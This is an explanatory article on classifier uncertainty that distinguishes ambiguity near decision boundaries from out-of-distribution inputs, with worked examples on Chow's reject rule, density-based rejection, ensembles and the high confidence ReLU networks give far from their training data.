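# Telling decision-boundary uncertainty from out-of-distribution uncertainty in a single classifier

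## Two reasons for a classifier to be unsure

A classifier is a program, trained on labelled examples, that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It usually also returns a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the chance that the answer is right. Confidence should be low in two situations. In boundary uncertainty, the input lies close to the dividing line between two learned classes, so it could belong to either. In out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, the input is unlike anything in the training data, so perhaps none of the learned classes applies.

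Suppose a classifier trained on thousands of labeled scans of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, is given a hasty stroke that could be a 1 or a 7, and then a picture of a shoe. One of the ten labels is right for the stroke, though even a careful person may not know which, while anyone can see at once that none of them fits the shoe. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) tests both cases. It adds digits with several plausible labels to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and calls the mixture Dirty-MNIST. For unfamiliar inputs it uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and shoes.

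### From an image to a confidence

A neural-network classifier works in two stages. The feature extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, passes the input $x$ through many layers and ends with a list of numbers, the feature vector $z = f(x)$, often several hundred numbers long. The space of all such vectors is the feature space. The last stage is a single linear layer. For every class $k$ it has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$, both learned in training, and it computes a raw score called a logit:

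$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Softmax confidence is the largest class probability, $\max_k p_k$. Softmax entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. With ten classes, it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when all ten are equally likely.

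Suppose a clear 7 gets a logit of 8 for class 7, 2 for class 1 and 0 for the other eight classes. Its confidence is 0.995 and its entropy is 0.04. The hasty stroke gets 8 for both 1 and 7 and 0 for the rest, so its confidence is just under 0.5 and its entropy is 0.71. The stroke lies on a decision boundary, the set of points where the two highest logits are equal. The boundary between 1 and 7 lies on the flat surface in feature space where $(w_1 - w_7)\cdot z + (b_1 - b_7) = 0$.

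Only the differences between logits affect the softmax, since adding 100 to all ten leaves every probability unchanged. Confidence therefore measures how far the leading class is ahead of its rivals, not whether $z$ resembles the feature vectors of the training digits. Nothing in training fixes where the shoe's feature vector falls, so the classifier may have low confidence because the vector is near a boundary, or confidently label the shoe a 3 because the vector is well inside that region. In the Dirty-MNIST experiment, softmax entropy separated ambiguous digits from clear ones, but it was arbitrary for the clothing pictures. Different networks trained on the same data could give the same picture low, middling or high entropy.

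### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD if it comes from a different one. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, describes OOD detection as the task of detecting when an input comes from a different distribution. The input may belong to a new class, like the shoe, or to a known class whose appearance has changed, like a heavily blurred 7. Any digit the classifier assigns to the shoe is wrong, but it may well still classify the blurred 7 correctly. Researchers also call OOD inputs near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the training data. For a digit classifier, a handwritten letter is near and a shoe is far. The distinction is a matter of degree, and no formula sets the cutoff.

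In the notation of *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a detector classifies an input as in-distribution (ID) when its score $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$, which the user sets so that most ID inputs pass. The simplest score is softmax confidence.

AUROC and FPR@95 measure how well a score separates OOD inputs from ID inputs. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random ID input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Suppose a test has twenty digits (ID) and five shoes (OOD). Seventeen clear digits get a confidence of 0.99, and three ambiguous ones get 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. The shoes get 0.95, 0.90, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.40. The shoe has the lower confidence in 91 of the 100 digit-shoe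 pairs, so the AUROC is 91%. Accepting 95% of the digits means accepting nineteen, which requires a threshold of at most 0.60. Three of the five shoes pass a threshold of 0.60, so FPR@95 is 60%.

Without the three ambiguous digits in the test set, the same scores give an AUROC of 100% and an FPR@95 of zero. Confidence looks like an excellent OOD detector as long as the ID test set contains nothing ambiguous. Mukhoti and colleagues criticized the standard benchmarks for this and built Dirty-MNIST to expose the problem.

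Their results on photographs also show how near and far inputs differ. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and scored inputs by softmax entropy. The AUROC was 94.4% for telling CIFAR-10 from pictures of house numbers, and 89.4% for telling it from CIFAR-100, which holds similar photographs of other kinds of object.

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) reports how well the length of the feature vector detects changes in appearance, using an image encoder trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. This score reached an AUROC of 0.99 on images averaged into coarse blocks and 0.80 to 0.95 on galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. It did not detect mild blur or changes of contrast, because training had made the encoder insensitive to them. This is arguably not a failure, because if blur doesn't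 change the features, it probably doesn't change the answer either.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians also sort uncertainty by whether more data of the same kind would remove it. They call the part it would remove epistemic and the rest aleatoric. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that "aleatoric" means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge", and they argue that the field uses each term for several incompatible quantities.

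*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht et al., 2026) illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with several doctors' opinions about a patient. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every doctor is undecided between two diagnoses, and epistemic if half are sure of one diagnosis and half are sure of the other. Averaging the opinions gives an even split in both cases.

Boundary and OOD uncertainty are defined by where an input lies, while aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are defined by whether more data would help, so the two distinctions do not always match. They do roughly match in these two examples. The hasty stroke's uncertainty can be called aleatoric because a thousand more strokes of that shape, each labeled with the digit its writer intended, might turn out to be half 1s and half 7s, and the confidence would rightly stay near 0.5. The shoe's can be called epistemic because Mukhoti and colleagues describe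 epistemic uncertainty as high at an input that training has not covered and lower once that input joins the training set.

The two reasons are easiest to tell apart when a decision boundary runs through a gap in the data. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) used measurements from a fresh catalytic converter and from one aged to the legal emission limit. The two groups of measurements lay well apart, with none from converters of intermediate age, because making those takes long and expensive runs on engine test benches. Any boundary between "good" and "bad" has to cross this gap, and the data do not determine where. An intermediate converter may fall right beside the boundary, but its class is uncertain because data are missing, not because the converter is inherently ambiguous. Boatas and colleagues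 preferred to have the system report such a converter as unknown rather than good.

Data can also be present but too sparse to determine where the boundary lies. *BaCOUn* (Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for training classifiers to report OOD uncertainty, therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty far from the data and uncertainty about the boundary's position within the data.

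In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) look for the second part by comparing many equally accurate models. In their example, ten such models judge university applicants. Five accept Mike and five reject him, but all ten accept Mary, whose grade average is only 0.01 higher. Because the models agree perfectly on Mary's exact input, Singh and colleagues also query them on slightly altered copies of each input. They count a prediction as ambiguous if it changes when either the model or the input is changed. They add that the resulting scores describe what a given family of models can predict reliably, not a property of the data.

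A digit classifier has a different reason to be unsure about a shoe. Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the probability of each label given the input, $p(y \mid x) = p(x, y)/p(x)$. If shoes never occur in the distribution of digits, then $p(x)$ is zero and the ratio is undefined, so there is no frequency with which shoes are 3s. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only in-distribution. Another million scanned digits would settle where the boundary between 1 and 7 lies, but they would not help with the shoe because none of them would be shoes.

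Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on how one sets up the problem. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from only its price and floor area. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and data on more houses will not help, but adding the location explains much of the difference. They also note that the right amount of uncertainty far from the data depends on what one may assume. If the true logits were known to be a linear function of the input, confident extrapolation in some directions would be justified.

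### What each kind of doubt calls for

For the hasty stroke, a sharper scan may help, or a clerk who can read the rest of the number on the form. Recording the pen's movement would help more because it gives the classifier another feature, as adding the location of the house did. None of this helps with the shoe, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The sensible responses are to refuse an answer or, if shoes keep arriving, to collect and label a set of them and retrain with an eleventh class. Boatas and colleagues also mention grouping unknown patterns into clusters and learning them as new classes.

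Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty wastes money in active learning, the practice of choosing which unlabelled inputs to pay people to label. A program that picks the inputs with the highest softmax entropy will pick the hopelessly ambiguous strokes, whose labels barely improve the classifier.

If the only possible response to doubt is to set the input aside for a person, a single score could serve for both kinds of doubt, provided it is low for both. Softmax confidence does not meet this condition, but the feature length in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* comes close, since it tends to be small for both ambiguous and out-of-distribution images.

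### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

Engineers who built reading machines met the first half of the problem in the 1950s. C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the best design for a machine that reads printed characters on business documents and may decline to answer "if the data are ambiguous". Chow's paper of 1957 and its sequel of 1970 both appear in Ashok Agrawala's reprint volume, *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The rule is to reject an input when its largest class probability is below $1 - t$, and to send what the machine rejects for "rescan or manual inspection". The threshold $t$ follows from costs:

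$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

Here $W_e$, $W_r$ and $W_c$ are the losses for an error, a rejection and a correct reading. If these are 10, 1 and 0, then $t = 0.1$ and the machine answers only when its answer has a probability of at least 0.9 of being correct. No other rule rejects fewer inputs at the same error rate.

Chow's 1970 paper works through the case of two equally common classes whose measurements follow normal distributions of equal variance. With means at 0 and 4, a standard deviation of 1 and $t = 0.1$, the rule rejects everything within 0.55 of the midpoint at 2. A measurement of 40 lies 36 standard deviations beyond the nearer mean, yet the rule accepts it as the second class with a probability that rounds to 1 in standard floating-point arithmetic. This is correct by Chow's criterion, because a 40 practically never occurs under the assumed distributions. Chow excludes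 regions where the input density is exactly zero before the analysis begins, and the theory does not cover inputs from any other source.

Dubuisson and Masson supplied the missing test in *A Statistical Decision Rule with Incomplete Knowledge about Classes* (1993). Boatas and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with it, print the two rules side by side. Ambiguity rejection is Chow's rule. Distance rejection looks at the mixture density, the overall density of inputs from all known classes together, and rejects when that is too low:

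$$f(x) = \sum_k P(k)\, f(x \mid k) < C_D$$

With $C_D = 0.02$, the measurement of 40 fails the density test because its density is around $10^{-282}$. The midpoint at 2 has a density of 0.054 and passes, so only Chow's rule rejects it. If the second mean moves from 4 to 8, the new midpoint, at 4, has a density of 0.00013 and fails both tests. Like the converter of intermediate age, it is both on the boundary and outside the data.

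Later work has kept the division but mostly renamed the second half. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, uses the terms ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same terms. Its reject score is the largest class probability, which is the quantity Chow used and, for a neural network, the softmax confidence.

Chow's 1957 design computed the density of the input under each class, so the sum needed for the distance test was easily available. A softmax classifier learns the class probabilities directly, without computing those densities. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities are $P(k)\, f(x \mid k)$ divided by the mixture density $f(x)$, so any factor common to all the classes cancels. An input that is a billion times rarer than another under every class can therefore have exactly the same ten probabilities.

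## A worked example in two dimensions

This cancellation is easy to follow with two classes of points $x = (x_1, x_2)$ on a plane. The left class follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution centered at (−2, 0), and the right class follows one centered at (2, 0). Both distributions have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the two classes are equally common. Since the distributions are known, Bayes' rule gives the exact class probabilities, so the example shows how a perfectly trained classifier behaves.

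### Four points

The density of an input under the right class is

$$f(x \mid R) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-\left[(x_1-2)^2 + x_2^2\right]/2}$$

The left class has the same formula with $x_1 + 2$ in place of $x_1 - 2$. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, measure how strongly an input favours the right class:

$$\ln \frac{p(R \mid x)}{p(L \mid x)} = \frac{(x_1+2)^2 - (x_1-2)^2}{2} = 4x_1$$

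The $x_2^2$ terms are the same for both classes and cancel, so the probability of the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-4x_1})$. A softmax over the logits $4x_1$ and 0 gives the same probability. The decision boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$, and $x_2$ does not affect either probability.

The height does affect the mixture density, which is the average of the two class densities:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 4)/2} \cosh(2x_1)$$

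Here $\cosh(u)$ stands for $(e^u + e^{-u})/2$. Four points are enough to compare the two quantities.

| Point | Position | Softmax confidence | Mixture density |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | centre of the right class | 0.9997 | 0.08 |
| (0, 0) | midway between the classes | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| (10, 0) | far out beyond the right class | about 1 | $10^{-15}$ |
| (0, 10) | far above the midpoint | 0.5 | $4 \times 10^{-24}$ |

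Softmax confidence is close to 1 at both (2, 0) and (10, 0), and exactly 0.5 at both (0, 0) and (0, 10). The density differs by less than a factor of four between (2, 0) and (0, 0), but is at least thirteen powers of ten lower at (10, 0) and (0, 10). An input has about a 3 in $10^{16}$ chance of landing at $x_1 = 10$ or farther right, yet the confidence is higher there than at the centre of the class.

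On this plane, Chow's rule with $t = 0.1$ rejects an infinite vertical strip from $x_1 = -0.55$ to $x_1 = 0.55$, which contains about 7% of ordinary inputs and the point (0, 10). A density threshold of 0.001 rejects both far points and at most 1.3% of ordinary inputs, but it accepts (0, 0). Neither confidence nor density can be computed from the other, and together the two tests distinguish all four points: (2, 0) passes both, (0, 0) fails only on confidence, (10, 0) fails only on density, and (0, 10) fails both.

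### Why the class probabilities do not determine the density

A network usually learns its class probabilities by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for one labelled example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Averaged over all inputs, the loss is

$$L(q) = \int f(x) \left[ -\sum_k p(k \mid x) \ln q(k \mid x) \right] dx$$

where $q(k \mid x)$ is the network's probability for class $k$ and $p(k \mid x)$ is the true one. The bracket is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, whatever the value of $f(x)$. The density is only a weight. It sets how much a mistake at $x$ costs and has no influence on the best answer there.

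Where the density is zero, every answer gives the same expected loss. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) face the same problem in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, which gives a theory of how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If an instruction never accompanied the task in pretraining, the pretraining distribution alone does not determine the right prediction, so they have to assume some way of extending that distribution. In practice, the problem also arises where the density is very low but not zero. A training set of ten thousand points from the two Gaussian classes will almost certainly contain nothing near (10, 0), so the training loss does not directly constrain the network's answer there.

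You could not recover the input density even from a perfectly fitted classifier. Suppose both classes were moved up ten units, to (−2, 10) and (2, 10). The $x_2$ terms would still cancel and the log-odds would still be $4x_1$, so the best possible classifier would have the same weights as before. Its output at (0, 0) and (0, 10) would also be the same, but the densities at those points would be swapped. The outlier would now be (0, 0), which was previously an ordinary ambiguous input.

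Rescaling the output cannot fix this. Temperature scaling, which is often used to correct overconfident networks, divides all the logits by a constant $T$ chosen after training. With $T = 2$, the confidence at (2, 0) falls from 0.9997 to 0.982, but at (10, 0) it is still within about two billionths of 1, and at (0, 0) and (0, 10) it stays at 0.5. Any other function of the class probabilities has the same problem, because it must return the same value for inputs with the same probabilities.

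The logits contain one number that the probabilities don't, an amount common to all the logits that the softmax ignores. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) uses it to represent the density, defining the density of $x$ as the sum of its exponentiated logits, $\sum_k e^{s_k}$, divided by a constant that is the same for all inputs. Ordinary training does not make this sum match the real density. In the Gaussian example, the logits $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$ yield perfect class probabilities, but the sum of their exponentials is about nine million times larger at (10, 0) than at (2, 0), while the true density is about $8 \times 10^{13}$ times smaller.

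Grathwohl and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training objective that fits the sum to the inputs themselves. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 92.9% of the photographs correctly, against 95.8% for an ordinary one. Its learned density distinguished CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 67%, against 93% for the ordinary network's softmax confidence. A classifier can be trained to represent the missing number, but estimating it well is much harder for photographs than for points on a plane.

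### Trained networks on two moons

The usual toy test for trained networks is the two-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, that only a curved boundary can separate. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a small network on it, with four layers of 128 units, and mapped the uncertainty over the surrounding plane. Softmax entropy was high only along the boundary. They also trained an ensemble of three networks with different random starting weights, and a map of the entropy of their averaged probabilities looked the same. Feature density, an estimate of how common an input's feature vector is among those of the training data, was high on the crescents and low everywhere else.

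Several other groups have drawn the same kind of map. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) finds that a network with a softmax output is certain everywhere except on the boundary. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) finds the same for a single softmax network, an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. All three are confident about points far from either crescent.

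Whether feature density works depends on the features. When Mukhoti and colleagues removed the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, feature density no longer showed where the data lay. The Gaussian example suggests why. A feature extractor that keeps $x_1$ and discards $x_2$ lets the final layer classify perfectly, but it maps (0, 10) to the same place as (0, 0). Van Amersfoort and colleagues observed something similar in a network trained on two Gaussian blobs. The network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a point from an empty part of the plane landed on top of the features of one class.

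The choice of density estimate also matters. *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) examines the features of a two-moons network with two hidden layers. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a class centre relative to the spread of the class, failed badly. It treats a class as an elliptical cloud, which is a poor description of a crescent. A score based on statistical depth, roughly how central a point is within a cloud of data, picked out the region that contains training data.

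Two moons is an awkward test of boundary uncertainty because the crescents barely overlap unless the noise is large, so much of the boundary runs through empty space. *UQGAN* (2022) trains a classifier together with a generator of artificial examples, and produces a class entropy and a separate estimate of the chance that an input is OOD. The method treats most points near the moons' boundary as OOD, which the paper describes as correct because there is hardly any real ambiguity there. The class entropy also rises far from the data, for numerical reasons, so a user needs both estimates to interpret a high entropy. When the moons are noisy enough to overlap, the data fill part of the boundary and the high entropy there reflects ordinary class ambiguity.

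### Five networks on a line

A one-dimensional example from Mukhoti and colleagues separates ambiguity from missing data. Each input is a single number with a label of 0 or 1. Inputs between −4.5 and −3.5 and between 3.5 and 4.5 are ambiguous because both labels occur there. There are no training data between −2 and 2. They trained five softmax networks on the same points.

All five networks had high entropy in the ambiguous bands, but in the gap they disagreed: at the same input, one could be nearly certain of label 0, another nearly certain of label 1, and a third undecided. A single network's entropy in the gap was therefore as arbitrary as it was for the clothing pictures. The entropy of the averaged probabilities was high in both regions, so it did not separate them either. Mutual information, which measures the disagreement between the networks, was high only in the gap.

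A small calculation shows why relying on a single network is a problem. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 for an ambiguous input. Each member's entropy is then 0.69, and so is the entropy of their average prediction. Now take an input in the gap, where there is no training data, and suppose half the members give label 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. The average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, but each member's entropy is only 0.06. Judged by any one network's entropy, the input in the gap would look much safer than the ambiguous one.

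Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the ensemble's average prediction has about the same entropy at two inputs, but the members disagree more about one of them, some members must have lower entropy at that input than at the other. Someone who trains a single network can't know in advance whether it is such a member. The result only applies where ensembles disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and they note that this doesn't happen with every architecture.

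### What averaging does to the boundary

Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive article from March 2023, shows the effect of averaging models by colouring a plane of red and blue points according to the prediction of one or more of them. With a single model, confidence rises steeply on either side of the boundary. As the reader adds models, the uncertain band around the boundary widens, most of all far from the data. The band widens more with piecewise-linear models, whose boundaries can bend, than with linear ones. Google PAIR explains that training usually does not constrain a model's predictions where it has no data, so different models give different answers there.

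The widening follows from the geometry of two linear models of the Gaussian classes whose boundaries both pass through (0, 0) but tilt 10 degrees from vertical, one to the left and one to the right. At (1, 0), close to the data, both models give the right-hand class a probability of 0.98. At y = 10, the boundaries lie 1.8 units to either side of x = 0, so at (1, 10) one model gives the right-hand class a probability of 0.05 and the other more than 0.999. The average is 0.52, whereas a single upright model would give 0.98.

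At (10, 0), however, both models still give a probability that rounds to 1, because a modest tilt does not bring either boundary near this point. Averaging lowers confidence only where the members disagree, and here they agree. The same limitation appears on the two moons data, where Mukhoti and colleagues attribute their ensemble's poor result to the simplicity of the data, which leads all the members to generalize in the same way. Google PAIR also cautions that the extra uncertainty depends heavily on the architecture. In its demonstration, moving one blue point to the lower right produces very different boundaries for the linear and piecewise-linear models.

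### A test against known probabilities

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tests six methods on two-dimensional data whose exact class probabilities are known. Four of the methods use neural networks, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. In the data, both classes surround the origin, and one extends farther out than the other. Most training points lie within about 30 units of the origin, and the OOD test points lie at 80 to 120 units and at 700 to 1,000.

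Within the data, all six methods gave fairly accurate probabilities. Far outside it, the neural networks mostly gave a probability near 1 and an estimated uncertainty near 0. These networks used ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and such networks tend to grow more confident with distance from the data. In a search over network sizes and training settings, the configurations that avoided extreme probabilities far from the data had also learned the task badly. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns to a preset default where it has no data, stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty.

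Some of the networks' extreme probabilities were justified. Under the distributions that Grefsrud and colleagues chose, one class is overwhelmingly more likely at great distances, as at (10, 0) in the Gaussian example. In the sparse outer part of one dataset, the networks matched the true class frequencies almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process was too cautious. A method that moves its probability towards 0.5 wherever data are scarce gives less accurate probabilities there.

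They trace the conflict to a simple counting problem. After $s$ observations of a class among $N$, a standard Bayesian estimate of that class's probability is

$$\frac{s + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the estimate leans towards one half. With $\alpha = 0$ it equals the observed frequency, which is unbiased, but a single observation then gives a probability of 1 with no uncertainty at all. With $\alpha = 1$, the same observation gives 2/3. The choice of $\alpha$ hardly matters when $N$ is large, but where there are few or no data it decides the answer.

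The estimate needs to be reported with its standard deviation, because the same formula can give the same probability from very different amounts of data. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability is 0.5 both when there are no observations and when 500 of 1,000 observations belong to the class. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.29 in the first case and 0.016 in the second.

Grefsrud and colleagues also ran an experiment in which both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, most of the network methods gave probabilities that varied widely with the training settings and the direction. Evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over class probabilities, gave 0.5 there under some settings, but its uncertainty was close to zero, which is correct only for an ambiguous input that is well covered by data.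 A Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the joint distribution of inputs and labels, gave about 0.5 with an uncertainty close to 0.29, the value for no observations.

This model's probabilities far from the data were also flawed. On the two main datasets they drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training set grew, and numerical errors where the densities are tiny may have caused this. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing from three small datasets, and two-dimensional examples may be a poor guide to networks that classify images. Grefsrud and colleagues still suspect that learning the class probabilities directly may never produce an uncertainty that depends on the density, and name density estimation and anomaly detection as the obvious alternatives.

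## Why confidence rises far from the data in ReLU networks

The neural networks that Grefsrud and colleagues tested mostly gave probabilities near 1 far outside their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks do this in almost every direction. The proof uses only the form of the function that a ReLU network computes, with no assumption about the training data.

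### One linear function per region

A ReLU unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, every layer is therefore affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant, and so is the whole network.

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. The units output $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x - 0.5)$. The logit of B is always 0, and the logit of A is

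$$s_A = 1 - 1.5\max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x - 0.5)$$

Below $x = 0$ both units are off and the logit is 1. Between 0 and 0.5 only the first unit is on, and the logit is $1 - 1.5x$. Above 0.5 both are on, and the logit is $0.5x$.

Larger networks have the same structure in more dimensions. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns of units being on or off. Each pattern that occurs corresponds to one region of the input space, the intersection of $N$ half-spaces, one per unit. These regions are polytopes, convex shapes with flat faces, and some extend to infinity. Within each polytope the logits are $s(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has a row $v_k$ for each class $k$ and the vector $a$ holds the constants. Hein and colleagues note that the same holds for networks with convolutional and residual layers, max and average pooling, and leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers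 instead of setting them to zero.

### Following a ray outwards

For any input $x$, the point $\alpha x$ moves along a ray from the origin as $\alpha$ grows. Each polytope is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave it and come back. There are finitely many polytopes, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one of them.

In that last polytope the leading class $k$ is ahead of a rival $j$ by a gap of

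$$s_k(\alpha x) - s_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

The second term is constant and the first grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The confidence is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-(s_k - s_j)}}$$

Every gap grows without limit, so the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence tends to 1. In the small network above, the gap to the right of 0.5 is $0.5\alpha$, so the confidence is 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. With ten classes, if all nine rivals trailed by that same gap, the confidence would be 0.943 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9996 at $\alpha = 20$.

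The first of the theorem's two conditions is that no polytope's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, because two classes with identical rows keep a constant gap between their logits throughout the polytope. The small network violates this condition for negative $x$, where both units are off, both rows are zero, and the confidence stays at 0.73 however far out the input lies. For this to happen in a layer of several hundred units, all of them would have to be off together. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would have identical rows, unless its output is constant anyway. They add that nobody knows how to enforce this exception in training.

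The distance from the data at which confidence becomes extreme depends on the network. Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and multiplied them by the smallest $\alpha$ that produced 99.9% confidence. The median $\alpha$ was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. Networks they had trained to be unsure about noise mostly needed a larger $\alpha$, but they also reached 99.9% confidence.

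High confidence far from the data can be correct, as at (10, 0) in the two-Gaussian example, but a ReLU network extrapolates to high confidence whether or not the data support it.

### Directions along a boundary

The second condition is that the theorem holds for almost every $x$. The exceptions are directions in which two rows tie for the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$. These directions run parallel to the decision boundary between the two classes, so neither class's logit grows faster than the other's.

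The two-Gaussian classifier, with log-odds $4x_1$, has one such line, the vertical through the origin, where its confidence is always 0.5. Along a ray one degree off vertical, confidence rises as the theorem predicts and passes 0.95 at a distance of about 42.

It is easy to work out how much of the distant plane remains uncertain. Confidence is below 0.95 where $|4x_1| < \ln 19 \approx 2.94$, which is a vertical strip reaching 0.736 to either side of the boundary. The strip keeps its width while a circle around the origin grows with its radius $R$, so the share of the circle inside the strip is

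$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{0.736}{R} \approx \frac{0.47}{R}$$

This is 4.7% at $R = 10$ and 0.47% at $R = 100$. An input placed at random on the larger circle would almost certainly get a confident label.

### Why adjusting the output does not help

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$, so the gap between logits still grows as $\alpha$ increases. With $T = 2$, the small network reaches a confidence of 0.993 at $\alpha = 20$ instead of $\alpha = 10$. With two classes, the scaling also doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. Heiss and colleagues likewise argue that standard calibration methods in general can make a network less confident on average but do not change which inputs it is least sure about.

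Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the distant inputs do not have low confidence. In the small network, Chow's rule with $t = 0.1$ accepts everything beyond $x = 4.4$.

Hein and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the architecture. As a contrast they analyse radial basis function (RBF) networks, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

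$$s_k(x) = \sum_l c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every training point all the bumps are close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Their second theorem says how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let $A$ be the largest of these sums. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

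$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, an input 2.5 units from the nearest training point has a confidence of at most 0.51. Raising $A$ to 1,000 increases that distance only to 3.3 units.

An RBF network avoids false confidence, but its confidence does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Trained on the two Gaussian classes, it would give a confidence of about 0.5 both at (10, 0), where there are no data, and at (0, 0), where the classes overlap. A user would know to distrust both predictions but could not tell from the confidence whether the cause was missing data or class overlap.

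### Entropy, variance and mutual information

Softmax confidence may be a poor summary, and another measure might reveal how far an input is from the training data. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) examines four measures: softmax confidence, the entropy of the averaged prediction, the variance of the class probabilities across several networks, and mutual information. The last three can be computed from an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout.

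Ulmer and Cinà multiply one coordinate of the input by a growing number and hold the others fixed. This suits tabular data, where a hospital might enter a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms and so multiply one coordinate by 1,000. As the number grows, the input eventually stays in one polytope of each network. They assume that the matrix $V$ of that polytope has no zero entries, for every network in the ensemble, and prove that all four uncertainty measures converge to fixed values. For a single network, if the column of $V$ for the scaled coordinate also has no duplicate entries, the probability of one class tends to 1.

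The assumption about zeros fails when a decision boundary runs parallel to a coordinate axis. In the two-Gaussian classifier, for instance, $x_2$ has no effect, so its column is all zeros. Ulmer and Cinà consider such cases uncommon. In one of their synthetic examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in a polytope whose matrix contained a zero.

Convergence along a single line requires neither condition. Each network's logits eventually change linearly with the scaled coordinate, so its softmax always converges, and so does any average over networks. The conditions matter for a stronger claim used in the proof, that far out the prediction stops responding to small changes in any coordinate. The absence of zeros is not enough to guarantee this. The logits $x_1 + 2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ have no zero coefficients, but their difference is $x_2$ however large $x_1$ becomes, so changing $x_2$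 still changes the probabilities.

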